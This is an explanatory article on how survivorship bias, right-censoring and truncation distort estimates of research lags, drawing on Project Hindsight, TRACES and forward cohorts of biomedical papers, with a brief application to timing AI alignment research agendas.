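# Survivorship bias and censoring in retrospective studies of research lags

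## What is a research lag, and how is it measured?

A research lag is the time from a stated event in research to a stated event in use, such as the years between the first synthesis of a drug and its routine prescription. Health researchers and economists have measured such lags for decades because the value of research depends partly on how soon people benefit from it. The best-known result is that research takes an average of 17 years to reach practice, a figure that, according to *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application*, has become common in policy debate. Many of the studies behind such figures start with a success and trace it back to its origins, so their lags describe only research that succeeded early enough to be studied. These lags may not apply to a project that has just begun.

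Measuring a lag requires dates for a start event and an end event. Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015), in *How long does biomedical research take?*, measured a lag of 23 years for amlodipine, a common tablet for high blood pressure. The start event was the first synthesis of the drug with its eventual use in mind, and the end event was the beginning of a concerted national effort to bring it into practice in the United Kingdom. The first trial in humans came 3 years after synthesis, the first phase III trial (the large kind that usually comes last before approval) after 6 years, and the first review of the accumulated research after 16. The first policy statement and implementation both came in year 23.

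A line of research has a lag only if its end event occurs, as it did for amlodipine. A compound that drops out in animal tests never reaches that event, so it has no lag.

Hanney and colleagues wanted events with clear dates in generally available records. They cut a list of nearly 200 candidates to 11, including the filing of a patent, the main publication of a result and approval by the regulator. They concede that the choice of a starting point is "to some extent arbitrary". The end point matters just as much, since amlodipine's lag would have been six years if they had measured it to the first phase III trial.

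### Tracing backward and following forward

Backward tracing means choosing finished successes and searching for the research that led to them. Hanney and colleagues took seven interventions already in use in cardiovascular disease and mental health, from screening for abdominal aortic aneurysms (dangerous swellings of the body's main artery) to cognitive behavioural therapy for depression, and traced each one back to an early point. The lags ran from 18 to 49 years. People like the method because knowing the outcome helps the analyst search for documents, and for the drugs even court records of patent disputes were useful. But a sample of successes, however large, contains no information about how many similar projects came to nothing.

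To build a forward cohort, an analyst sets a rule for entry, collects the projects or papers that meet it, and records what happens to each. Ioannidis (2006), in *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings*, summarizes a cohort of 101 articles from six top basic science journals, published between 1979 and 1983, that all clearly promised a major clinical application. By 2003, researchers had tested 27 of the technologies in a published randomized trial, and 19 had at least one trial with a positive result. When Ioannidis wrote, five were in licensed use, one of them widely. The cohort includes the 74 technologies without a published trial, whereas an analyst tracing backward from treatments in use could have found at most five of the 101.

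"Forward" describes how projects enter the sample. The analyst may do all the work decades later, from old journal volumes, as long as the entry rule depends only on what was visible at the start. *Identifying and understanding factors that affect the translation of therapies*, the protocol for a newer study, illustrates choices an analyst has to make beforehand, such as the entry rule and the end event. It admits preclinical studies (work done before any testing in humans) of promising interventions in high-impact journals from 1995 to 2015, and its end event is at least one trial at phase II or later with a positive finding.

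An entry rule also limits how far a cohort's results generalize. Papers in leading journals that promise a new treatment are not typical research, so their success rate may not hold for research in general.

### Whether research pays off, and when

A headline figure such as "17 years" does not distinguish between two quantities. The payoff probability, p, is the share of research projects that would ever pay off, given unlimited time. The lag distribution, F(t), is the share of those eventual successes that pay off within t years. If F(10) is 25%, a quarter of the eventual successes pay off within ten years, regardless of how many other projects never do.

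*Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* reports both kinds of figure in one sentence. Only about 25% of high-impact basic science articles with clear therapeutic or preventive potential had led to a clinical trial after 20 years, and when translation occurred, the median time from the discovery to the first highly cited human study was 24 years. The 24-year median is a point on a lag distribution, meaning that half of the successes took 24 years or less. The 25% figure is the share of articles that had succeeded by a given date, which mixes p with F(t). It differs from p because a few of the remaining articles may lead to a trial in year 21 or year 30. The two numbers can't simply be multiplied, because a first trial and a highly cited human study are different end events.

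For a new project, the chance of a payoff within t years is the chance that it ever pays off, multiplied by the share of eventual successes that arrive in time:

chance of payoff within t years = p × F(t)

With p = 10% and F(10) = 25%, the chance of success within ten years is 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025, or 2.5%. Of 1,000 projects that start together, 100 will eventually succeed, 25 of them within ten years. Someone who knew only the lag distribution might put a new project's chance of success within ten years at 25%, which is ten times too high, and someone who knew only p would put it at 10%, which is four times too high.

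An average lag does not determine F(t). Suppose half of all successes take four years and the other half take 30. The mean is 17 years and F(10) is 50%. If instead every success takes between 15 and 19 years, the mean can still be 17, but F(10) is zero. In *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011) criticize studies of lags in health research for favoring averages, with little attention to distributions, and for "almost never" measuring the same thing.

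Statisticians have a standard model with the same structure, the mixture cure model. It comes from cancer research, where some patients are cured and will never relapse. *Using mixture cure models to address algorithmic bias in diagnostic timing* applies it to autism, a condition that will never appear in some children. In the notation used here, the share of projects without a payoff after t years has two parts. Projects that will never pay off make up 1 − p, and projects that will pay off but have not yet done so make up p × (1 − F(t)). Subtracting both from 1 leaves p × F(t), the share that has paid off by year t. *Dynamic Prediction in Mixture Cure Models* calls the model's two components "incidence" (whether the event will ever happen) and "latency" (when it happens, if it does).

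The multiplication is exact, but p and F(t) must be defined by the same start and end events, and the new project must resemble the projects used to estimate them. It is much harder to check that the projects are similar than that the events match.

### Failed, unfinished and missing projects

Suppose an analyst in 2020 wants to measure how long painkillers take to get from the laboratory to the pharmacy. A laboratory reported a promising compound in 1995, but it damaged the liver in early trials, and the company developing it dropped it in 2001. If the analyst starts from the painkillers on sale in 2020, the sample leaves out this compound. The resulting lag accurately describes the drugs on sale, but applying it to promising compounds in general is survivorship bias, which means drawing conclusions about all projects from those that succeeded.

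A different compound, first reported in 2008, is still in trials in 2020. An analyst with a forward cohort can record it as "no payoff after 12 years". Statisticians call such a project right-censored, meaning that it is in the data but its payoff had not occurred when observation stopped. The record is still useful because it rules out every lag shorter than 12 years, but it does not show whether the payoff will come later or never. *Variable selection in mixture cure models using elastic net penalty* makes the same point about patients. A censored patient may be cured or may still have the event later, and the observation alone does not reveal which.

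Suppose a laboratory reports a painkiller in 2010 and the drug reaches pharmacies in 2024. An analyst working in 2020 from a list of approved drugs would have no row for it at all. This is right truncation, in which a project is missing from the data because the event that ends its lag had not occurred by the study date. If the analyst repeated the study in 2030, the list would include the painkiller but still not the compound that failed in 2001.

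An analyst knows that a censored project exists and how long it has run so far, but knows nothing about truncated projects, usually not even how many there are. Guo (2011), in *Censoring and Truncation*, describes this as the difference between partial information and no information, and gives an example from the early AIDS epidemic. The data set covered 258 adults and 37 children who had caught the virus and developed AIDS by 30 June 1986, so it omitted people who had the virus but were not yet ill on that date. Animal shelters have made a similar mistake. They traditionally calculated length of stay from only the dogs that had left, which *Use of Kaplan-Meier and Cox regressions* calls misleading, since it leaves out the dogs still in the kennels.

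Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, illustrate the mechanism with people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. Someone whose symptoms began on 20 March could be in that sample only if they died in less than 16 days, and for someone who fell ill on 31 March the limit was five days. Short intervals are therefore overrepresented. Likewise, the painkiller study of 2020 can include a compound from 2010 only if its lag is at most ten years, and one from 2016 only if its lag is at most four.

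Seaman and colleagues add that, without further assumptions, such data cannot show what share of cases takes longer than the longest interval the sample could contain. Ideally, they write, one would take a random sample of people at the initial event and follow them, which is a forward cohort. (Sampling projects while they are in progress brings a distortion of its own, length bias, because long-running projects are then more likely to turn up.)

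### Who uses lag figures

Research funders mostly want to shorten lags. Hanney and colleagues note that a shorter time from research to benefit raises the rate of return on the money spent, other things being equal. A single total is of little help here, because a funder needs to know how long each stage takes, and which delays are waste and which are needed to test a treatment for safety. Morris and colleagues write that the reliance on averages "blindfolds" investment decisions. A funder choosing which projects to support also needs p, which cannot be estimated from a lag study that includes only successes.

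Economists use lags to compute the return on research spending. Their usual model relates productivity in one year to spending in many earlier years, so they need the whole shape of the effect over time. Alston, Pardey and Ruttan (2008), in *Research Lags Revisited*, describe a "gestation" lag before research has any effect, an "adoption" lag while the effect rises to its maximum, and then a decline. They found that researchers typically assume a length and shape without testing them, which can change the estimated return a great deal. Wang, Alston and Pardey (2025), in *R&D lags in economic models*, compared the main models on long-run data for US agriculture and preferred a lag distribution stretching over 50 years. Total spending includes money spent on failed projects, so this approach does not select successes as backward tracing does. It measures how the effect of a year's spending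 on a whole sector spreads over later years, which is a different quantity from F(t).

A newer group of users works on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) write in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* that the name covers several research programs whose aims can conflict. Researchers divide the work into agendas, each a named line of research with a shared problem and approach. Anyone choosing among agendas faces a deadline, after which results would come too late to affect the AI systems they were meant for.

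Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive already affect choices about safety research. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers it plausible that very capable general-purpose AI will arrive before the end of the decade, so it covers only safety measures that developers can build into current systems and leaves out foundational work that "could take many years to bear fruit". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that many preparations "may not mature in time" if the shortest forecasts are right and human-level AI arrives between 2026 and 2029, as some heads of AI laboratories expect.

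People who face a deadline and have little history of their own to go on may borrow a lag prior, an initial estimate of an agenda's time to payoff based on lags in other fields. They need to estimate p × F(t), the chance that an agenda pays off in time, where p is the probability that it ever pays off, t is the number of years left before the deadline, and F(t) is the share of successes that arrive within t years. Suppose the deadline is five years away. One agenda has a 40% chance of ever paying off, but only 10% of such successes come within five years, so its chance of paying off in time is 4%. A second agenda has a 10% chance of ever paying off, but 60% of such successes come within five years, so its chance of paying off in time is 6%. If the deadline were 40 years away, nearly all successes of either kind would arrive before it, and the first agenda would be about four times as likely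 as the second to pay off in time.

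## What did the early tracing studies find, and which cases did they leave out?

In the 1960s and 1970s, four American studies traced finished innovations back to the research behind them. The Defense Department paid for the first, Project Hindsight, which covered weapons. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds civilian science, followed with TRACES in 1968 and a study by Battelle, a research institute, in 1973. Comroe and Dripps published the fourth, on heart and lung medicine, in 1976. The analysts mainly wanted to know what kind of research innovations depend on, and information about lags was a by-product. Hindsight found almost no role for science done without a practical purpose, while the other three found a large one. Much of this disagreement comes from how far back the analysts looked and what they counted. All four samples contained only successes, so none could be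 used to estimate the probability that research leads to an innovation.

### How Hindsight traced weapons

In the mid-1960s the Defense Department faced questions about its research budget, including whether NASA and the NSF could supply the same knowledge. It wanted to learn which management practices make research useful, and how much of the improvement in its newer weapons came from research it had paid for. The final report, *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), covers 20 systems, including ballistic missiles, torpedoes, sea mines, a howitzer, a transport aircraft and a navigation satellite. The organizers chose them to balance equipment types, not at random, and preferred systems with a comparable predecessor.

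Teams of military and civilian scientists and engineers spent about three months on each system. They compared it with its predecessor and listed the science and technology that the older system had not used. For each item, they asked the engineers who had used it where it came from, interviewed that source, and repeated the question until they reached the originator. They counted what they called Research or Exploratory Development Events, in which someone had a new idea and did the first work to test its feasibility. A component might depend on a single event or a long chain of them.

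The teams documented 710 events and classed 91% as technology and 9% as science. The simplest case was the M-102 howitzer, which was much lighter than the gun it replaced and had about 40% more range. Five to seven events accounted for the improvement, including a better steel and a method of welding aluminum. About 50 events accounted for the improvement from the Minuteman I missile to the Minuteman II.

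The teams started from the weapon because pilot studies had shown that researchers often don't know where others apply their results. A search that began with the researchers would have missed many uses. The teams added an event to the sample only after verifying that a weapon system used it. Colonel Raymond Isenson, who directed the project and wrote the final report, accepted that this focus on research known to be useful risked "potentially significant errors of omission".

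The teams also limited how far back they searched. If the predecessor had used a cruder form of a technology, they traced the technology only to when engineers developed the predecessor. Otherwise they stopped at about 1945, though they accepted some science events from as early as 1935. Development of the Hound Dog, an air-launched missile, began in 1956, so the cutoff capped its measured lag by excluding technology events more than about 11 years earlier.

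Isenson reported that results from directed basic research, meaning basic research done to solve an assigned problem, took about nine years from conception to use in weapons. Some results from undirected research, done to expand knowledge, took 20 years or more. These figures cover only results that eventually went into a weapon and were recent enough to fall inside the study's time window.

In *Project Hindsight* (*Science*, 1967), Sherwin and Isenson reported that only 10% of the innovations had existed when engineers designed the earlier system. The method partly guarantees this result, because the teams listed only what the earlier system had not used. Sherwin and Isenson also attributed just two of the 710 events (0.3%) to undirected science, but added that this did not call into question the value of such science over 50 years or more. Even highly applied research often needed five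 to ten years before it fitted into a large system, so they were not surprised that weapons seldom used undirected science within 20 years.

### Civilian and medical innovations

The 0.3% figure displeased supporters of basic research, some of whom complained in letters to *Science* that the time frame was too narrow. The NSF responded by commissioning TRACES (Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science). Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology, working closely with NSF staff, traced five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the videotape recorder, magnetic ferrites (compounds used in early computer memory) and matrix isolation (a technique for trapping reactive molecules so that chemists can study them).

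TRACES had no 20-year limit, and some of its histories begin in the 1850s. The ferrite history starts with crystal chemistry in 1895 and runs through telecommunications, ceramics and the theory of magnetism, with gaps of many years between events. Most of the activity came in the 1930s, and the history ends in the early 1950s, when computer makers first used ferrites commercially.

The TRACES researchers sorted events into non-mission research, which scientists did to understand something without special regard for its use, mission-oriented research, which had a specific application in mind, and development. About 70% of the events were non-mission, and these were most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation. The timing of the two kinds of research differed:

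| Years before the innovation | Non-mission events already completed | Mission-oriented events already completed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30% | 22% |
| 20 | 70% | 38% |
| 10 | 85% | 62% |

Like TRACES, Battelle's follow-up for the NSF covered a much longer period and gave early scientific events far more weight relative to technology than Hindsight did.

Comroe and Dripps started from the ten most influential treatments for heart and lung disease. They found 2,500 publications that had contributed to one of these treatments, and 60% were basic research, according to *Necessary, but Not Sufficient*, a review of how regulators judge the benefits of animal research. Choosing the most influential treatments selects for success even more strongly than choosing treatments in use, because it also excludes modest successes.

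In *Basic research and health*, Grant, Green and Mason (2003) collected the papers underpinning five advances in the intensive care of newborns and analyzed them with bibliometric methods, which use publication records in place of expert recollection. After a time lag of about 17 years, they could describe only 2% to 21% of the underlying research as basic, which they judged to be at odds with the 60% from Comroe and Dripps. The fields and methods differ, so this result doesn't prove the 60% wrong for heart and lung medicine, but it does suggest that the figure doesn't apply to medical research in general. Grant and colleagues also began with successful advances, so their study doesn't correct for the selection of cases.

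### Why Hindsight and TRACES disagreed

The look-back limit explains part of the gap. Of every 100 TRACES events, 70 were non-mission. Seventy percent of those happened more than 20 years before the innovation, so a 20-year limit would leave only 21. The other 30 were mission-oriented research or development. The limit would leave about 19 of them if all were mission-oriented research, and all 30 if all were late development work. The non-mission share would therefore drop from 70% to between 41% and 53%. That is still far from Hindsight's results, so the other differences in design must matter too.

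One difference between Hindsight and TRACES is the kind of innovation they studied. Hindsight mostly compared a weapon with an earlier weapon of the same kind, and did not analyze the knowledge they shared. A new version of an existing missile needs little new physics, because the physics went into the first version or came from textbooks. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering traced less than 16% of the technology events to science done after 1935. The rest came from nineteenth-century theory, from trial and error, or from inventions that needed no scientific explanation. TRACES studied innovations such as the videotape recorder, which had no close predecessor, so their histories included the science that a Hindsight team would have treated as common background.

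The two groups also defined their categories differently. Suppose a physicist makes a new magnetic material out of curiosity, and an engineer later builds a component with it. TRACES defined non-mission research by motive, so the physicist's work would qualify. Hindsight classified the development of a new material for some function as technology, so a Hindsight team might well have put the same work in that category. Hindsight's teams shared definitions and a standard form, while each TRACES team classified its events independently, which left more room for judgment.

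Even among the events they classed as science, Hindsight's teams judged that 98% were motivated mainly by a practical problem. They made this judgment after the work had proved useful, and a scientist who knows how a project ended may remember its original purpose differently.

TRACES also stopped counting at the innovation, while Hindsight continued through the development of the system. Much engineering happens late, and in the Minuteman II about 60% of the recorded events came after development had started. Hindsight therefore included many late technology events of a kind that TRACES left out, which widened the difference between their results.

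Each funder got a result that supported its own kind of spending. Lane (2023), in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, argues that the Defense Department had attempted an objective analysis and that the NSF used "very unscientific" studies to discredit it. TRACES did classify research loosely, which gives this complaint some support. But Hindsight's predecessor rule favored recent engineering just as strongly as the long histories in TRACES favored early science, so neither design compared science and engineering neutrally.

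Defenders of the 20-year window cite Hindsight's timelines to argue that it was not too narrow. For the systems with a timeline, the number of recorded events falls as one goes back beyond about five years before development. If the window had cut off a busy period of research, the counts should stay high or rise toward its edge. The defenders conclude that 20 years was a reasonable limit for mature systems, and that the two studies complement each other because they cover different kinds of innovation.

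This is fair evidence that a slightly longer window would not have added many events of the kind the teams were already finding, but weaker evidence about early science. In TRACES, non-mission research was most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation, and a study that looks back only 20 years cannot detect an earlier peak. Hindsight's predecessor rule would also reduce the number of early events recorded, whatever the true history was.

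Incomplete searching could have the same effect. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering estimated that the teams had found between a third and a half of the events that a more exhaustive search might have identified. Coverage ranged from 20% for the C-141A transport aircraft to over 95% for two sea mines, and was better where the people who had done the work were easy to reach. Participants in older work are probably harder to find, and they remember less. The teams used old files as well as interviews, which only partly solves the problem.

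Analysts could have compared equipment much further apart in age, such as military radios from 1916 and 1966, but nearly every component and technique would have been different, and the older history would have been harder to reconstruct.

Karl Kreilkamp, a philosopher who worked at the NSF, published a harsh critique of Hindsight in 1971. His most important objection was that the teams counted every event equally. The transistor was one of the few contributions from basic science, and it changed how engineers built computers and then weapons. The teams gave it the same weight as a small improvement in manufacturing. Kreilkamp also wanted historians and management scholars to have a larger part in the work.

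Isenson defended equal weights in the final report. He argued that a transistor would be of little value in a missile's guidance computer if the other parts were leaky capacitors and lead storage batteries, so all the events within one weapon have essentially equal value. This shows that the weapon needed each part, but not that every part was equally hard to replace or mattered equally to other weapons. Isenson himself named transistor technology among four groups of scientific events that were especially important because so many systems relied on them.

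The dispute over weights also affects lags. Because 91% of the 710 events were technology, their average lag would mostly reflect engineering advances. It would be a poor guide to how long something like the transistor takes to reach a weapon, though a funder of long-term research may care most about such cases.

### The research missing from the samples

None of the four studies followed a cohort of research projects forward in time. Hindsight's 710 events all contributed to a weapon, the five TRACES innovations had all come into use, Comroe and Dripps started from treatments that had already changed medicine, and Battelle's study also worked back from innovations. If the Defense Department had funded ten times as many failed projects between 1945 and 1963, a search that began with the same 20 weapons could have found the same 710 events and the same lags.

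Isenson made one rough calculation that comes close to a success rate. He assumed that the 20 systems involved about 1,000 events, multiplied that number by the median cost of an event, and added the cost of getting each idea ready for use. The total was about $600 million, or 6% of the estimated $10 billion that the Department had spent on research from 1945 to 1963. This is a share of money rather than of projects, so it does not give the probability that a project paid off. The other 94% also includes research used in weapons outside the sample and research that had not yet had time to reach any weapon.

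Unfinished research must have made up a considerable part of the remainder. Most of the systems had entered development by the early 1960s, and the teams stopped collecting data in 1967. If even highly applied research often takes five to ten years to be used in a large system, many projects from around 1960 could not yet have appeared in one, and right truncation kept them out of the sample.

Some research was missing because it proved useful elsewhere. The Department had spent about $10 billion on science and technology over the period, and industry and other federal agencies about $6 billion. Isenson reasoned that, if defense needs had played no part, roughly 40% of the knowledge in weapons should have come from those other sources. The actual share was about 6%, counting defense contractors' research as indirectly funded by the Department.

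That comparison helps to answer whether the military could rely on civilian research. But it is a poor guide to how often civilian research succeeds, because a sample of weapons excludes discoveries that led instead to a new drug or a better factory.

Failed programs can still appear in a backward trace if something useful came out of them. The Air Force never put its Navaho missile into service, but engineers used knowledge from the program widely in other weapons, and the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering cites it as an example of productive research planning. Whether an analyst records Navaho as a success depends on whether payoff is defined as a working Navaho or as any use in any weapon. Programs that produced nothing useful do not appear under either definition unless someone searches for them separately.

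### What tracing shows well

A backward trace can show that a particular success depended on a particular piece of research, even if the study includes no failures. Sometimes a few traces are enough to refute a general belief. The Department had approved development of three systems, the Bullpup missile, the C-141 aircraft and the Lance missile, after assurances that the necessary knowledge was already available. The timelines showed that it was not, and about 41% of the recorded events for the Lance came after development had started. Isenson thought that engineers had extrapolated too optimistically from their experience with earlier systems.

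Traces can also show that an innovation had many sources rather than one breakthrough. Hindsight's teams found that weapons improved through many modest advances that worked together, and that almost no single event or small group of events accounted for much of the gain. More than 100 events went into making the Mark 56 sea mine about ten times as effective as its predecessor. Such a system has a separate research lag for each contribution, and it may not be possible until the last essential piece is available.

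One piece of research can also have several lags. The teams found at least 20% of the 710 events in more than one of their 20 systems, and they believed that over 80% had contributed to three or more applications outside the sample. An analyst who starts from a weapon that used the research late will therefore measure a longer lag than one who starts from the first weapon to use it.

Hindsight's teams also recorded how each idea had reached the people who used it. For scientific research, 53% of the ideas arrived through published reports and 45% through personal contact. For engineering design, 79% arrived through personal contact. TRACES added cases in which applied work raised questions that led to later non-mission research, and that research often proved crucial to the innovation. A single figure for the time from discovery to use would not show this back-and-forth.

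Researchers still use the method on recent successes. *Necessary, but Not Sufficient* describes a study of two approved drugs that counted only the most influential publications. The study linked the cancer drug ipilimumab to 433 publications over 46 years, and the cystic fibrosis drug ivacaftor to 355 over 47 years. The publication counts show how much earlier work each drug drew on, but the years span each drug's whole literature, so they don't measure how long any one discovery took to reach patients.

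Tracing is least reliable when analysts use it to explain why some projects succeed. Chait, Lyons and colleagues (2007), in *Enhancing Army Science and Technology*, drew on a repeat of Hindsight carried out between 2004 and 2006. The repeat covered the Abrams tank, the Apache helicopter, and the Stinger and Javelin missiles, all in service, and looked for the factors crucial to their successful development. Hindsight's teams had listed similar factors, including a recognized need, a source of ideas, available money and good communication with users. These factors are plausible, and the successful projects had them. But canceled weapons may have had them all too, so an analyst would have to study those programs to find out whether any of the factors made success more likely.

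## How often does promising research pay off when it is followed forward?

A forward cohort includes the failures that backward tracing leaves out, so it can show how often research succeeds as well as how long the successes take. Medical researchers have built several such cohorts. In the best known, about a quarter of the papers that promised a new treatment had led to a randomized trial after roughly 20 years, and 5% had led to a licensed treatment. Success rates in other cohorts range from under 5% to over 50%. Much of this spread comes from differences in what counts as success, since many more ideas reach a first human study than reach ordinary medical practice.

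### Papers that promised a treatment

In *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003), Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis assembled the cohort of 101 articles that Ioannidis later summarized. They looked for randomized trials and licensed uses up to October 2002, so each technology had about 19 to 24 years to reach either stage.

The biggest loss came before trials, since 74 technologies had none by 2002. Of the 27 tested in trials, 19 (70%) had at least one favorable result, but only five of those 19 (26%) were in licensed use. With only five successes, the 5% estimate is imprecise, and its standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 11%.

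Waters and Prasad (2021), in *How often do highly promising cancer biology discoveries translate into effective treatments?*, built a similar cohort for cancer. They searched for articles from 1999 to 2009 that mentioned cancer together with "highly promising", "groundbreaking", "landmark" or "breakthrough". They kept original studies, reviews and commentaries about treatments or preventive measures still at an experimental stage, from cell cultures to non-randomized human trials. By June 2020, after a median follow-up of 15 years, 17 of the 88 articles (19.3%) described something that had come into clinical use. Because several articles covered the same treatment, the 88 articles contained 70 separate claims, of which 12 (17.1%) had succeeded.

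This rate is nearly four times that of the older cohort, but Waters and Prasad included ideas at a much later stage of development. One of their 17 successes is a 2005 newsletter item about a vaccine against the virus that causes cervical cancer. Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was already expected, and the agency approved such a vaccine about eight months later. An idea at that stage is far more likely to succeed than a new laboratory result. Waters and Prasad also matched articles to treatments generously. They credited three general articles about dendritic cells, a type of immune cell, with the approval of sipuleucel-T, a dendritic-cell therapy for prostate cancer.

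Industry involvement was associated with success in both cohorts. In the older one, it was the strongest predictor of testing in humans, and Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues estimate that having an author from industry sped up the process about eightfold (95% confidence interval 3 to 19). In the cancer cohort, 5 of 11 articles with industry funding succeeded, compared with 6 of 59 without it. Neither cohort shows whether companies moved the work along faster or picked the ideas that were already closest to use.

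### When the payoffs arrive

Waters and Prasad report a median lag of 4.4 years and a maximum of 12.1 for their 17 successes. They also draw a Kaplan–Meier curve, a standard graph of how events accumulate over time that can include unfinished cases. Their curve appears to leave those cases out. They say it describes the adopted therapies, and its vertical axis shows the percentage of adopted therapies, up to 100%. A curve for all 88 articles would have leveled off near 19%.

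Their curve is therefore an estimate of F(t), the timing of the successes seen so far, and contains no information about p. They also list the lag for each success, which makes it possible to calculate both shares:

| Time since the article | Successes so far | Share of the 17 successes | Share of all 88 articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 9 | 53% | 10% |
| 10 years | 14 | 82% | 16% |
| To June 2020 | 17 | 100% | 19% |

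The cohort's five-year adoption rate was 10%, but someone who saw only the curve might give a new "breakthrough" a better than even chance of adoption in that time. Every article had more than ten years of follow-up, so the five-year and ten-year figures will not change with longer follow-up, though the figure in the last row could still rise.

Five of the 17 articles appeared less than a year before the approval that made them a success. Their lags cover only the very end of development, which also helps explain the short median.

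Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation shows that only 5% of animal-tested therapeutic interventions*, included therapies that had not been approved. They collected 367 therapies from 122 systematic reviews and dated each one from its first published animal study. Of the 281 therapies whose first animal study was more than ten years old, 50% had entered a human study, 40% had entered a randomized trial, and 5% had been approved. The researchers could not estimate an overall median lag because fewer than half of the 367 therapies had reached a human study.

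The median times, which could be calculated only for therapies that reached each stage, were 5 years to a human study, 7 to a randomized trial and 10 to approval. The approval figure is based on 14 therapies. It doesn't mean that a therapy typically takes about ten years to go from animal studies to approval, because most therapies may never be approved. If fewer than half ever are, the median time to approval across all therapies is undefined, however long the follow-up.

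A table of lags can also contain an infinite value when many studies are still unpublished at the end of follow-up. Stern and Simes (1997), in *Publication bias*, followed studies that a hospital ethics committee in Sydney had approved between 1979 and 1988, and asked the investigators in 1992 what had become of them. The median time to publication was 4.8 years for studies with statistically significant results and 8.0 years for those with null results, and the 95% confidence interval for the second figure ran from 6.9 years to infinity. So many of the null studies were still unpublished in 1992 that the data could not rule out a median beyond the end of follow-up, and in that case the method gives no finite upper limit. Too few studies with borderline results had been published for the researchers to estimate a median.

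A project without a payoff may still succeed, but this becomes less likely as time passes. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues found that technologies without a published human study after 10 to 12 years were unlikely to get one later. Simple arithmetic shows why this can happen even if some successes are slow. Suppose 30 of every 100 technologies eventually reach a human study, 27 of them within 12 years. At year 12, 73 technologies remain untested, and only three of those will ever reach a human study. A technology that started with a 30% chance now has a chance of about 4%. In general, the chance that a project will ever pay off, given that it has not done so after t years, is:

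p × (1 − F(t)) / (1 − p × F(t))

The 10-to-12-year finding applies to a first human study, which comes early in a treatment's development, so a technology without a license after 12 years may still get one. Three of the 17 successes in the cancer cohort took between 10.6 and 12.1 years, and the longest gap Ineichen and colleagues found between a first animal study and a first clinical study was 44 years.

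A follow-up that is too short will make promising research seem to pay off less often than it does. *Animal to human translation*, a 2019 scoping review, describes a cohort of 51 requests to animal ethics committees. Very little of that work had reached patients, but the analysts had followed it for only ten years, which the review says may be too short to develop a treatment.

### What counts as a payoff

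Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues (2026), in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, show how far a success rate can move when only the definition of success changes. They gathered 1,257 studies from 1990 to 2010 that tested treatments for acute injuries, such as burns and damage to the spinal cord or lungs, in rats and other small animals. Twenty percent of the studies led to a human trial. Among the treatments involved, the researchers identified 83 drugs with enough clinical data to classify:

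| Outcomes counted as success | Drugs | Share of the 83 |
|---|---|---|
| First-in-class approval for the injury tested in animals | 3 | 3.6% |
| Also approvals for that injury with caveats, such as a drug that followed others of its class | 7 | 8.4% |
| Also approvals limited to certain countries | 12 | 14.5% |
| Also approvals for a different condition | 41 | 49.4% |

Entwistle and colleagues' 3.6% success rate for new preclinical therapies is based on 83 drugs that had already produced clinical data, so it omits treatments that never got beyond animals. If one in five treatments reaches a trial, as one in five of the studies did, the success rate from the animal stage is about 0.7% (0.20 × 3.6%). This is a rough estimate, because the 20% is a share of studies and the 3.6% is a share of drugs.

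An early end event can be a poor guide to a later one. The treatments whose animal studies most often led to trials were minocycline (an antibiotic), body cooling, erythropoietin and progesterone. All four failed or gave inconclusive results in the larger trials. Even approval may not be final. Growth hormone for burns was one of the three full successes, but in a trial with critically ill adults, 44% of those who received it died, compared with 18% of the others. The drug is now effectively off limits for such patients.

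In the cancer cohort, the success rate falls by half if success requires evidence that patients live longer. Eight of the 88 articles (9.1%) meet that standard, with a median survival gain of 2.8 months. The FDA had approved most of the other treatments on surrogate endpoints, which are measurements that stand in for survival, such as the time until a tumor grows.

Hutchins, Davis and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting translational progress in biomedical research*, used a much weaker end event but applied it to ordinary papers. They found that by the end of 2014, a clinical trial or guideline had cited 25% of the research articles from 1995 in PubMed, the main index of medical literature. The share was 30.4% for papers indexed only under human topics and 14.1% for papers with no human topic. Hutchins and colleagues compare such citations to shots on goal. Clinical articles cite about 25 sources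 on average, and a citation may only provide background, so the 25% figure is not a rate of new treatments.

Their figures by type of article are harder to interpret: 26.1% for reviews, 18.3% for research articles and 6.7% for other items. These can average 25% only if nearly all the papers were reviews, so the breakdown presumably covers a different set of papers or a different period.

### Starting from grants

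Project Retrosight, which Wooding, Hanney and colleagues (2014) describe in *Understanding factors associated with the translation of cardiovascular research*, started with grants rather than papers. The team listed 1,347 grants for heart and stroke research awarded between 1989 and 1993 in Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, then prepared 29 detailed case studies from interviews, publications and funders' files. Twenty-three of the 29 projects had informed a policy or a product, and 19 had contributed to better health or health care. All 14 clinical projects had some effect outside academic research, compared with 9 of the 15 basic ones. The researchers warn that basic research usually takes longer to have such effects, so some of the other six may have needed more time.

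These shares are far higher than any licensing rate, partly because the team counted small contributions, such as informing a patient leaflet. They also can't be read as success rates for the 1,347 grants, because the team first surveyed the grant holders, classed each grant as having a high or low payoff, and drew about equal numbers from both groups. If most grants had a low payoff, the 29 cases make the average grant look better than it was. The sample also came only from researchers who answered the survey. Of the first 28 selected, six declined, and the team could not complete three of the remaining case studies. Researchers whose grants had produced little may well have been less willing to take part.

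Drawing equal numbers suited the team's main purpose, which was to learn how successful projects differ from unsuccessful ones, a comparison that Hindsight could not make. In Retrosight, the researchers on all five clinical projects with the greatest effect outside academia had thought through how their results might reach practice, compared with those on only one of the four clinical projects with the least effect. The numbers are small, and the people who looked for common factors knew which projects had succeeded, so this is only a reasonable hypothesis.

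### Promising research and typical research

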